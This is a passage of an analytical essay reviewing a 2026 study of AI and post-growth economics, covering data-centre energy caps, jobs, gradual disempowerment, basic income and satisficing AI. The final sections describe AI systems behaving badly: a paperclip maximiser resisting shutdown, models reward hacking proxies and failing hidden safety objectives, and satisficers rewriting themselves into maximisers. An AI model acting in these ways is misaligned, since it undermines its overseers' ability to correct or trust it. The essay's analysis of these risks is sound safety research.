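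Jefim Vogel, one of the study's authors, and Jason Hickel tested whether such cuts are fast enough in a 2023 paper. They counted emissions from imported goods and still found absolute decoupling in 11 of 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019. But at the rates those 11 had achieved, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. This finding seriously challenges the view that existing policies are enough. It is weaker as a forecast, because solar power and batteries have become much cheaper and governments could do far more to replace fossil fuels.

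Energy use would rise much faster under AI-driven growth than at past growth rates. Since 2000, world GDP has grown by 3.3% a year and energy demand by 1.9%, so the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1.4% a year. If this improvement continues and income per head grows at its past rate of 2.07%, energy use per person would rise by only 0.7% a year. At the 18% growth of the study's AGI scenario, it would double about every four and a half years, and at 30% growth, in less than three. In the intelligence explosion scenario, where income per head rises about 490-fold between 2025 and 2050, each person would use around 350 times as much energy by 2050.

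Nobody could build power stations that quickly. Either shortages of energy and equipment would stop the growth explosion early, or growth would have to come from things that need far less energy than today's output. The study's warning of an environmental catastrophe is reasonable if AI produces 18% growth with physical goods and machines. It has much less support at the growth rates Goldman Sachs or the OECD expects. At those rates, the IEA thinks energy policy and technology matter much more than the extra growth.

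A solar-powered economy could stop adding carbon dioxide to the air and still clear forests, mine more metal and release more synthetic chemicals. Post-growth economists have a stronger case on these environmental limits than on climate alone, because replacing coal with solar panels doesn't reduce harms such as fertiliser runoff.

### How good is degrowth research?

Even if growth makes environmental limits harder to respect, degrowth research may not offer a workable alternative. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth and post-growth in 2024 and concluded that almost 90% offered opinions rather than analysis. Few used data, and even fewer used formal models. Most of the policy advice came with no evaluation of the policies, and the better studies of public opinion suggested that degrowth would not win enough support.

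Defenders of the field object that the review selected papers with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title, which leaves out relevant work under other names, such as the paper presenting the EUROGREEN model's results, "Feasible alternatives to green growth". They also argue that a young field needs conceptual work, and that philosophical papers shouldn't be judged as statistical studies.

The first reply is convincing, because a search that misses some of the field's best-known models will make the field look less quantitative than it is. But it doesn't answer the complaint about policy advice, which also applies to O'Neill and his co-authors. They recommend a long list of measures for AI without estimating the effects of any.

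Van den Bergh's alternative is "agrowth", which means ignoring GDP and setting rules strict enough to keep the economy within environmental limits, whether it might then grow or shrink. This position is difficult to counter with the study's arguments, because the study's remedies for rebound would also work under agrowth.

### Caps, budgets and taxes

O'Neill and colleagues propose resource caps and Pigouvian taxes, which charge polluters for the damage they do. For example, a government could cap the total electricity that data centres use each year, divide that amount into permits and let companies trade them. If efficiency then doubled, companies could do twice as much computing, but this rebound couldn't push their electricity use above the cap.

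Wiesner and colleagues suggest that people and institutions could also have "compute budgets". Software could enforce these budgets by letting an AI system train or test itself only within a fixed allowance of energy or carbon. Developers could include energy use in the reward during training, so that a model learns to avoid wasteful reasoning.

An energy cap would slow AI development but wouldn't stop it. The IEA reports that leading AI chips have done 30% to 40% more computing per watt each year, and that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If both trends continued for five years, the same electricity would support about 4.5 times as much computing, and reaching a given level of performance would take about 1/180 of the computing it takes now. A cap that protected the climate could therefore still allow very dangerous models.

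A tax fixes the price and lets companies decide how much to use. Suppose a government charges $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide and a data centre runs on gas that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The tax adds 8 cents to each kilowatt-hour, or about $700 a year for every kilowatt. With the costs in the earlier example, computing becomes only 7% more expensive, so even with an elasticity of 1.5, its use would fall by just 10%. The tax would do much more to encourage the company to switch to clean electricity, which would avoid the charge.

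In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a cap is better than a tax, and when a tax is better, if regulators don't know how much it will cost companies to cut back. A cap is better when damage rises steeply beyond some point. If a town's wells can safely supply 100 million litres a year, the council should limit the amount, because companies could empty the wells if a tax were set slightly too low. A tax is better when damage rises gradually and cutting back could suddenly become very expensive. One year's carbon emissions from data centres change the climate only slightly, so a tax that misses its target for a year does little harm.

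Post-growth economists often prefer caps to taxes because they see planetary boundaries as limits that nobody should cross. AI gives them another reason, since its electricity demand is hard to predict. The IEA's projections of data centre electricity use in 2035 range from 700 to 1,700 TWh, and a government that relied on a tax would learn the result only afterwards. The choice of what to cap also matters, because a cap on electricity treats solar and coal power alike, while an economy-wide carbon cap lets companies find the cheapest ways to cut emissions.

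### Moving the data centres

Either policy could drive production abroad. Data centres can move more easily than steelworks because they send their results by cable instead of shipping goods. If a country with clean electricity turns away a data centre and the developer builds it where each kilowatt-hour produces twice as much carbon, the centre's emissions double. Governments could instead charge for the energy used to provide imported AI services, but they would need energy data that most AI companies don't publish.

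Moving a project to another state can also be difficult. Some services need to be close to their users, and the best sites have long queues for grid connections. By January 2026, developers had asked to connect large projects, most of them data centres, totalling more than 230 gigawatts to the Texas grid. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but a developer leaving another state could still wait years for a connection.

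American states have usually competed for data centres, and at least 37 had tax incentives for them in late 2025. That has begun to change. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted almost 400 new data-centre bills in a year. Only 11% of the bills in the 2026 legislatures dealt with new or larger incentives, compared with 32% in an earlier count. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

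On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide pause on new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. It lasts one year, while officials study the effects of data centres on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, describe industry fears that other Democrats will follow Hochul. Legislatures in fourteen states have considered restrictions, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reports that a bill with strict permanent rules was on its way to Hochul in early December.

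New York hasn't given up economic growth, so a growth-oriented government can evidently restrict data centres when enough voters object. But a pause on construction is much weaker than the cap O'Neill and his co-authors want. Data centres worldwide use on average only about 48% of their power capacity, so existing sites could use considerably more electricity even if no new ones were built.

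## What happens to income, power and purpose if AI does the work?

O'Neill and colleagues expect automation under capitalism to enrich the people who own the machines. They quote the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who told the *Financial Times* that the rich would use AI to replace workers, which would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". Hinton blamed the capitalist system, not AI. O'Neill and colleagues add that if AGI causes mass unemployment, governments will need a wealth tax and a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Without these, inequality would rise and people couldn't afford the goods that AI produces.

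Owners could get much richer without most people getting poorer. In the study's AGI scenario, income per head in 2050 is about 15 times its 2025 level. With that growth, labour's share of income could fall from 53% to 3.5% without lowering average pay. Inequality would be extreme, but Hinton's forecast would be right only if pay also fell in absolute terms.

Some of the gains could also go to customers. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that if AI companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If a few companies win instead, a growing share of the gains would go to their owners. Both outcomes are possible under capitalism, so enforcing competition law could prevent some of the inequality that Hinton predicts.

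### When automation costs jobs

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI may take over only some of them. Suppose a tax return takes an accountant ten hours and AI learns to do six of those hours' work. If the price of a return falls by the same 60%, more people will pay for one. With *ε* for the price elasticity of demand, the total hours that accountants work change as follows:

*hours after / hours before = 0.4^(1 − ε)*

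| Elasticity | Returns | Accountants' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Down 60% |
| 0.5 | Up 58% | Down 37% |
| 1 | Up 150% | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 295% | Up 58% |

This is the rebound effect again, applied to labour instead of energy, but here a large rebound helps because the extra production keeps people in work. The resource caps in the study's roadmap would limit some of that production along with the rebound in energy use, so a country with strict caps would have a greater need for shorter hours or guaranteed jobs. The roadmap includes those policies too, but presents them and the caps as answers to separate problems.

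Extra demand can't help workers if AI does all ten hours. People might still find work, but if a machine does an hour's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. While people still do many essential tasks, better machines make their work more valuable. Once only a few such tasks are left, too many workers compete for them. Healthy wages in the early years of AI are therefore weak evidence about what would happen later.

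### Jobs and pay in 2026

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The gap is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million jobs there would have been at that pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the gap is mostly due to companies not hiring workers, rather than laying them off.

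AI is only one possible cause of the decline. The report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing somewhat supports these explanations, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganised their work around it. The figures for entry-level jobs are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. But software companies are among the heaviest users of AI and also hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have cut back on hiring anyway.

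Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, with signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced people in some sectors.

Labour's share of business income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, as Crosby reports in *A new low for American workers* (2026). On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

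Most of the decline, however, came before modern AI. The first measure stood at 63.9% in early 2000 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Workers have lost 11 percentage points since 2000, roughly 7 of them by 2010. Economists disagree about how much weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income each contributed to the long decline, as International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) explains. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks recent productivity gains also predate AI.

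AI may have contributed to the latest drop in labour's share of income, which fell by 0.9 points in a single quarter while corporate profits rose by 9%. But the long-run data are better evidence that owners were already gaining relative to workers than that AI is the reason.

Even under an optimistic forecast, many workers lose out. In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers may still have to change occupation, and only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the bottom two fifths of the pay scale, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the top two fifths.

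### What poorer countries supply

O'Neill and his co-authors also claim that AI worsens ecologically unequal exchange, in which poorer countries provide more materials, energy and labour through trade than they get back. These countries supply minerals for hardware and do much of the insecure, low-paid work of preparing data, while a few companies in rich countries collect most of the value. The researchers add that AI trained on Western data could marginalise other languages and cultures.

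The study doesn't measure any of this, but a 2023 *Time* investigation gives some idea of pay and working conditions. Workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could filter them out. OpenAI was paying their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Spencer (2026), in *Rethinking the economics of AI*, cites research that finds this kind of work often directly harms health.

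Jason Hickel and colleagues estimated in 2022 that rich countries had gained a net 12 billion tonnes of raw materials and 188 million person-years of labour through trade in 2015. They valued everything gained at $10.8 trillion, but that figure depends on using rich-country prices. Many economists would object that wages in poor countries are low largely because productivity is low, and that poor countries would be worse off without the trade. The physical quantities are less disputable than the money value. Both cover the whole economy and don't separate out AI.

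AI could also take this work away. If it replaces a call centre in Manila, the wages Filipino workers earned become revenue for a company in California. The American government can tax that company and share the money with Americans, but the Philippines can't easily do the same. A basic income or job guarantee in each country would not address this problem. The study suggests that AI should be a global commons, which at least addresses it, but gives no rule for sharing the proceeds.

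### Does AI target meaningful jobs?

People lose more than pay when they lose a job they value. To examine whether automation threatens such jobs, O'Neill and colleagues used a survey of 2.7 million people by the pay-data company Payscale, conducted between June 2013 and June 2015. They scored each occupation by averaging the percentage of workers who were fairly or extremely satisfied with their job and the percentage who said their work made the world a better place.

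They then compared the scores of 417 occupations with two estimates of exposure to automation, one by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne from 2013 and one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues from 2023.

| | 2013 estimates | 2023 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of exposure | Probability that computers could take over the occupation | Share of tasks that a language model with added software could at least halve in time |
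| Slope (standard error) | −0.166 (0.013) | +0.046 (0.020) |
| Adjusted R² | 0.269 | 0.010 |
| Predicted score with no exposure | 69.9% | 59.7% |
| Predicted score with full exposure | 53.3% | 64.3% |

In the older estimates, the jobs most open to automation were the less satisfying ones, and exposure accounted for about 27% of the variation in job satisfaction between occupations. In the newer estimates, more satisfying jobs are slightly more exposed, but exposure accounts for only 1% of the variation. The paper's main text claims that AI "now threatens to automate" tasks in satisfying and meaningful occupations such as teaching and therapy. That is true of some occupations, but the regression shows almost no overall link between exposure and satisfaction.

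The scope of the measure changed between the two columns, as well as the technology. Frey and Osborne considered automation in general, including robots that do physical work. Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and the software built on them, so a job like dishwashing scores low however dull it is. Part of the old link could have disappeared because the new measure leaves out many unpleasant manual jobs. Both columns also use the same survey answers, so the comparison can't show whether AI has made any job better or worse.

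A job can be exposed to AI without being replaced by it. If AI halves the time a teacher spends on marking, the teacher counts as more exposed, but may have more time for pupils and a better job. The school could also employ fewer teachers, and the newer exposure score would be the same in either case. McKinsey expects the largest job losses in office support, retail and transport, which looks more like the older pattern.

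### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could lead to catastrophe just by becoming a better or cheaper option than a person in nearly every role, even if no AI deceives anyone or seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people. The first is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second, which the researchers think matters more, is that these systems need human work to function. Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies make things that people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to educate their citizens and keep their consent.

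If AI does the work, people lose influence as both workers and consumers. A strike achieves little when software can quickly replace the strikers, and people without wages have little spending to withhold in a boycott. Competition makes it hard to hold back from automating, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses to a faster rival. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement. Companies that profit from automation can then use their money to influence governments and public opinion.

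Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose control. For example, if the economy grows a hundredfold and people's share falls to 5%, they are five times as rich as before but direct only a twentieth of its resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities, even though entertainment may be almost free.

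*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. Countries that live off oil or minerals often neglect their people, because the government's income doesn't depend on a healthy and educated workforce. Drago and Laine fear that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have the same incentive. Corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so most rich countries are still far from this position.

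This route fits the phrase "economic alignment problem" better than the study's own scenario of an AI trained to want growth. But it starts from Kulveit and colleagues' view that existing institutions are fairly well aligned with people and that AI could undo this, whereas O'Neill and his co-authors think the economy is already misaligned. This route also makes some post-growth remedies look less safe. If a country let AI do the work and paid everyone a basic income, its government would no longer need its citizens, whether or not it pursued growth. Guaranteed jobs would hardly help, because the government could do without that work too. O'Neill and his co-authors partly recognise the danger when they say that redistributing income isn't enough, since wealth also brings power.

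Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these societies still depend on other people's work and consent, including that of the soldiers who would have to enforce an unpopular order.

The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and long-serving autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and avoided the curse. A commenter on *the intelligence curse an essay series*, a forum post of the essays, said Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove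 much about institutions.

Drago and Laine accept that democracy can break the intelligence curse. They are less hopeful about autocracies. Fear of revolt has sometimes made autocratic rulers generous, but AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt futile.

Another difficulty is that the scenario requires gradual change. The same reader thought it implausible that AI would become able to do every job without becoming dangerous in some other way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could easily interrupt that progress, since voters would have strong reasons to act while governments still needed them. That makes early action more likely, but voters might not choose policies that preserved their influence.

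### Income without work

The study's table of remedies lists universal basic income as an answer to the replacement of human labour. But O'Neill and his co-authors also warn that a basic income could leave a "meaning vacuum" and propose spending the money on socially valuable jobs instead. They also cite retirees as proof that people can build an identity around care, learning and community. If retirees can do this without paid work, it's not obvious why people on a basic income couldn't, though retirees usually expected to stop working and nobody thinks less of them for it.

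The largest American trial of cash payments found no sign that recipients' lives collapsed. OpenResearch, a research organisation that Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Results published in 2024 showed that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Leisure time increased more than any other use of time. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second.

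Evidence from temporary, moderate payments suggests that they don't make people give up work. It's much weaker evidence about a world without jobs, because the recipients knew the money would end and most people around them still worked.

An experiment in a refugee camp in Bangladesh separates work from income more directly. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. One was given simple paid work, another the same money without the work, and the third only a small fee. The work improved mental wellbeing far more than the money alone, and two thirds of those with jobs were willing to work another week without pay. People in a camp have unusually little else to do, so the effect might be smaller in Vienna or Chicago, but the result supports the 2026 study's view that a payment doesn't fully replace a job.

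Some prominent economists share this view. According to Spencer, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson all reject basic income because it provides money without work. Spencer objects that economists used to treat work only as a burden and now risk treating it as nearly always good. A warehouse job that ruins someone's health doesn't remedy a lack of purpose.

### A guaranteed job in Gramatneusiedl

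In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, a district of the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, after its textile factory closed. The unemployed had more free time than before, but they borrowed fewer library books, and the men walked more slowly and lost track of their days.

In October 2020, the regional employment service began offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for more than a year. Participation was voluntary and began with a training course. Some participants then moved into subsidised jobs with private employers, while others did work such as gardening, carpentry and renovation in a new social enterprise.

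The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly divided the 62 participants into two groups, one of which started four months after the other. The early starters had higher incomes and felt more secure. They also reported more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Their physical health didn't change. The scheme cost just under €30,000 per person a year, about as much as a year of unemployment costs the Austrian state in benefits and lost taxes.

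These impressive results cover exactly the losses that Jahoda and her colleagues recorded. But results from 62 people in one small town can't show whether a country could create millions of useful jobs. Part of the value of a job may also come from knowing that somebody needs the work done, and a guaranteed job would lose that if everyone knew AI could do it better. O'Neill and his co-authors suggest work in mental health support, education and environmental restoration, where people may prefer a human or where there is more to do than anyone pays for.

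Creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services doesn't require a post-growth economy. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to fund such jobs with the revenue from AI's productivity gains.

### Shorter weeks and taxes on wealth

If AI took over a fifth of all work, a country could cut the working week from 40 hours to 32 and in principle keep everyone employed. Spencer thinks economists now neglect this option. Workers tend to like shorter weeks. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that tried a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. Their burnout fell and their job satisfaction and health improved, compared with employees at 12 organisations that made no change. The 141 organisations had volunteered, so they were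 probably the ones where a shorter week was easiest to arrange.

Shorter hours may make workers happier without creating jobs. France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000, and Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer found no significant rise in employment when they compared regions that the change affected to different degrees. A clerk can't cover the hours a surgeon gives up. Paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours' work also makes each hour 25% more expensive, which gives employers another reason to buy AI.

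A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2024 that a 2% minimum tax on the world's billionaires would raise $200 to $250 billion a year, or about $30 for each person on Earth. That could pay for a useful programme, but not for a basic income.

Wealth taxes have also been hard to keep. Twelve OECD countries had one in 1990, but only four did in 2017. Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that when a Swiss canton lowered its wealth tax rate by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43% within six years. Some of that increase came from rich people moving in from other cantons, which is easier than moving abroad, but the finding shows how sensitive revenue can be to the tax rate.

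In the study's AGI scenario, income per head would be 15 times as high, so the same $1,000 a month would take less than 1% of GDP and cost would no longer be the main obstacle. Whether anyone paid it would depend on who controlled the income, which is again the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. Public or worker ownership of AI would avoid the need to tax the money back.

### How much is extra income worth?

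The post-growth case relies partly on the claim that once needs are met, additional income "does not significantly improve human wellbeing", as O'Neill and his co-authors put it. In the best-known study supporting this, published in 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising at an income of around $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit in reports that 33,391 employed Americans gave through a phone app.

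Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. In 2023 they reported that for most people, happiness keeps rising with income well beyond $100,000. It levels off at about that income only among the unhappiest fifth, perhaps because money doesn't relieve troubles such as heartbreak or depression. In 2024 Killingsworth found that multimillionaires were considerably happier than people earning $500,000 a year. The 2026 study's claim is therefore too strong as written.

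But the effect of income on happiness is small, and it depends on proportional changes in income. The 2023 paper puts the difference in typical happiness between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 at about five points on a 100-point scale, or about 1.2 points for each doubling. If that pattern held, the fifteenfold rise in the AGI scenario would add fewer than five points. Moving $10,000 from someone on $250,000 to someone on $15,000 would raise the recipient's happiness about 12 times as much as it lowered the giver's. This is a better argument for post-growth economists than the claim that extra income does nothing, because it favours sharing without denying that people like being richer.

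In 2022, Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported on an experiment in which 200 people in seven countries each received $10,000. Recipients in the poorer countries gained about three times as much happiness as those in the richer ones, though people with household incomes as high as $123,000 still benefited. Money can also matter less in societies organised differently. Eric Galbraith and colleagues surveyed 2,966 people in 19 small communities with very little cash income and found an average life satisfaction of 6.8 out of 10, about the same as in many rich countries.

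None of this shows how people would feel if AI earned the money for them. Everyone in Killingsworth's original sample had a job, so the people with high incomes mostly also had the status, company and daily routine of well-paid work.

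## Would AI that aims for enough be safer than AI that maximises?

Post-growth economists want an economy to provide enough instead of as much as possible, and O'Neill and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems. They start from the paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system doesn't hate anyone, but more material always means more paperclips, so it turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including people. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

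O'Neill and his co-authors blame optimisation for such outcomes and recommend satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any objective to the extreme. The thresholds are "non-substitutable", so plenty of food can't make up for a lack of clean water. They find it "harder to imagine" a paperclip disaster from an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise GDP.

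That modest claim is probably right. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), the study's source for the paperclip story, Bostrom also considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Such a system could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so even with this limited goal it might keep using resources to check indefinitely.

### When a higher score means a worse result

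Developers usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they train a model on a proxy, a measure that roughly tracks it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true objective as *r\** and the proxy as *r̃*, and calls the difference the proxy gap:

*Δ = r\* − r̃*

Early in training, the model's answers usually improve as its proxy score rises. Later, it finds unusual answers that score well without being good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

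*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with a reward for the surface features of legal writing. The model's answers became longer, with more citations and jargon, and it stopped committing to a conclusion, because the reward didn't penalise avoiding the question. Its proxy score rose on 84 test examples it hadn't trained on, but its true performance didn't improve.

A simple formula shows how a threshold could help. Suppose a model with a proxy score of *s* has a true value to its users of *s − s²/20*. The true value peaks at 5, when the score is 10, then falls to zero at a score of 20 and −15 at 30. A maximiser would keep raising the score anyway. A developer who stopped at 8 would get a value of 4.8, close to the best possible, but one who thought 25 was enough would get −6.25. The threshold therefore has to be below the point where a higher score stops meaning a higher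 true value, and nobody knows in advance where that is.

AI companies already limit how hard they optimise a proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common method in which a model loses reward as its answers diverge from a reference model's. It also recommends checking the finished model against human judgements not used in training.

Aiming for enough doesn't help much if the measure leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models scored well on the reward they could observe but badly on hidden safety objectives, and further training by trial and error didn't correct this. A model could reach a modest threshold on the visible reward and still fail the hidden objectives.

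### The Doughnut as a target

*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gaffney, Luers, Felix Creutzig and others, proposes steering the development and use of AI towards planetary stability. O'Neill and his co-authors want the Doughnut to supply the indicators for this principle.

The hypothetical AI scenario in the paper's Doughnut chart shows why thresholds matter. In it, four social dimensions improve, but three others get worse and the pressure on climate and water increases. If a government added everything up, a large enough gain in health could outweigh the lost jobs and extra emissions. With non-substitutable thresholds, no gain in health could make up for them.

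But the chart only partly follows its own rule. Where a dimension had several indicators, O'Neill and his co-authors averaged them, so a good result on one can hide a bad result on another. This is reasonable in a chart for people to read, but an AI system aiming at the average could improve whichever indicator was easiest and neglect the rest.

A bigger problem is that the world is far from the Doughnut, and a satisficer can scale back its efforts only after it has reached its thresholds. Seven planetary boundaries have been crossed and billions of people lack essentials, so an AI told to get everyone into the Doughnut could have decades of hard work ahead of it, and nearly as much reason as a GDP maximiser to gather resources and power.

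The AI might also find terrible shortcuts. A smaller population would use fewer resources, and many social indicators are percentages of the population, so killing the people in greatest need could improve the figures on both rings of the Doughnut. Developers could add a rule against this plan, but they would have to anticipate every other plan like it. The Doughnut has twelve social dimensions, including political voice, but none for privacy or for people's ability to switch the AI off. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must put too little effort into the qualities those measures omit.

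### A learning agent in a toy Doughnut

Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, come closest to putting the idea into practice. The two policy levers in their toy model are how much society consumes and how efficiently it turns consumption into social benefit. The environmental indicator measures a resource that regrows unless it falls below a tipping point, and the social indicator measures how well society meets people's needs.

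Each indicator's result, *v*, is its average over time minus its threshold, so a positive result means that society has done well enough on average. People could still go without for part of the period, as long as the good years made up for it. The researchers combine the results, with weights *w* that add up to 1, into a Doughnut score:

*D = Σ w × v + P × Σ w × max(v, 0)*

*P* is 0 if both results are positive and −1 otherwise. Inside the Doughnut, the score is therefore the weighted average of the two results. Outside it, the second term cancels any positive result, so only shortfalls count. The table uses equal weights. Its last column shows what would happen if the researchers capped the score at zero.

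| Environmental result | Social result | Doughnut score | Capped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the first two rows, society is already inside the Doughnut, but a better environmental result still raises the score from 0.15 to 0.25. An agent that learns from this score has no reason to stop once it has achieved enough. In the third row, the social result is half that of the first, but the score is higher because a better environmental result makes up for it. The environmental surplus stops counting towards the score only in the last row.

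Maximising this score could even take society to the edge of the Doughnut. Results of 0.6 and 0.01 would score 0.305, more than anything in the table, but a tiny error in the social measure could mean that people were below the minimum.

Vrizzi and O'Neill admit that their score is "not fully consistent with the Doughnut", because the Doughnut follows the principle of strong sustainability, under which a better result on one indicator shouldn't compensate for a worse result on another. They say they are looking for other approaches. Capping the score would at least remove the reward for further gains once society had enough.

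The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard form of trial and error. It starts from a setting of the two levers, tries changing them, and keeps an estimate of the long-term reward for each change. After 30,000 practice rounds of 50 steps each, it can reach the Doughnut while avoiding barriers the researchers placed on the route. This shows that an ordinary maximiser can reach the Doughnut in a very simple world. Vrizzi and O'Neill didn't compare it with a satisficing agent, and an agent that can only move two levers can't do anything dangerous.

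They also trained a classifier to predict whether a given pair of lever settings leads into the Doughnut, and it was right 96.8% of the time. Always guessing "outside" would be right 91.2% of the time, because that is the share of settings that lead outside. The classifier therefore cuts the error rate from 8.8% to 3.2%, which is useful but much less impressive than 96.8% accuracy sounds.

### Why a satisficer may still choose an extreme plan

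AI safety researchers were discussing satisficing long before the study. Stuart Armstrong, who helped develop the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer could be as dangerous as a maximiser.

The post describes an agent that is content once its expected number of paperclips reaches nine. A reader pointed out that this agent would accept a tiny chance of an enormous number. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected total of ten, though the agent would almost certainly end up with none. An agent that counts at most nine paperclips in any outcome would reject this gamble, but it would have a reason to keep making sure it had nine, which is the problem Bostrom described.

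Armstrong's main argument concerns agents that can rewrite themselves or build other agents. By definition, a maximiser gets at least as high an expected score as a satisficer in the same position. So a satisficer with a difficult target could try to reach it by turning itself into a maximiser, and that may be the easiest way.

Another reader gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would always take the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which isn't enough. As a maximiser she would take the ten, which raises her expected total to exactly nine, so she makes herself a maximiser before the game starts.

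The example is contrived, and Sally could avoid the problem by choosing a complete strategy in advance instead of deciding at each step. But then she would behave like a maximiser anyway. The best objection to Armstrong is that a satisficer whose present plan is good enough has no need to become a maximiser. Armstrong replies that it has no need to avoid becoming one either, because that would also meet the target.

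O'Neill and his co-authors might answer that they want several thresholds, not one. A reader of Armstrong's post made this point too, arguing that maximising one thing could ruin the chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong showed that the thresholds can be merged. With two goals *U₁* and *U₂* and thresholds *N₁* and *N₂*, the agent needs only to keep the smaller margin above zero:

*U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)*

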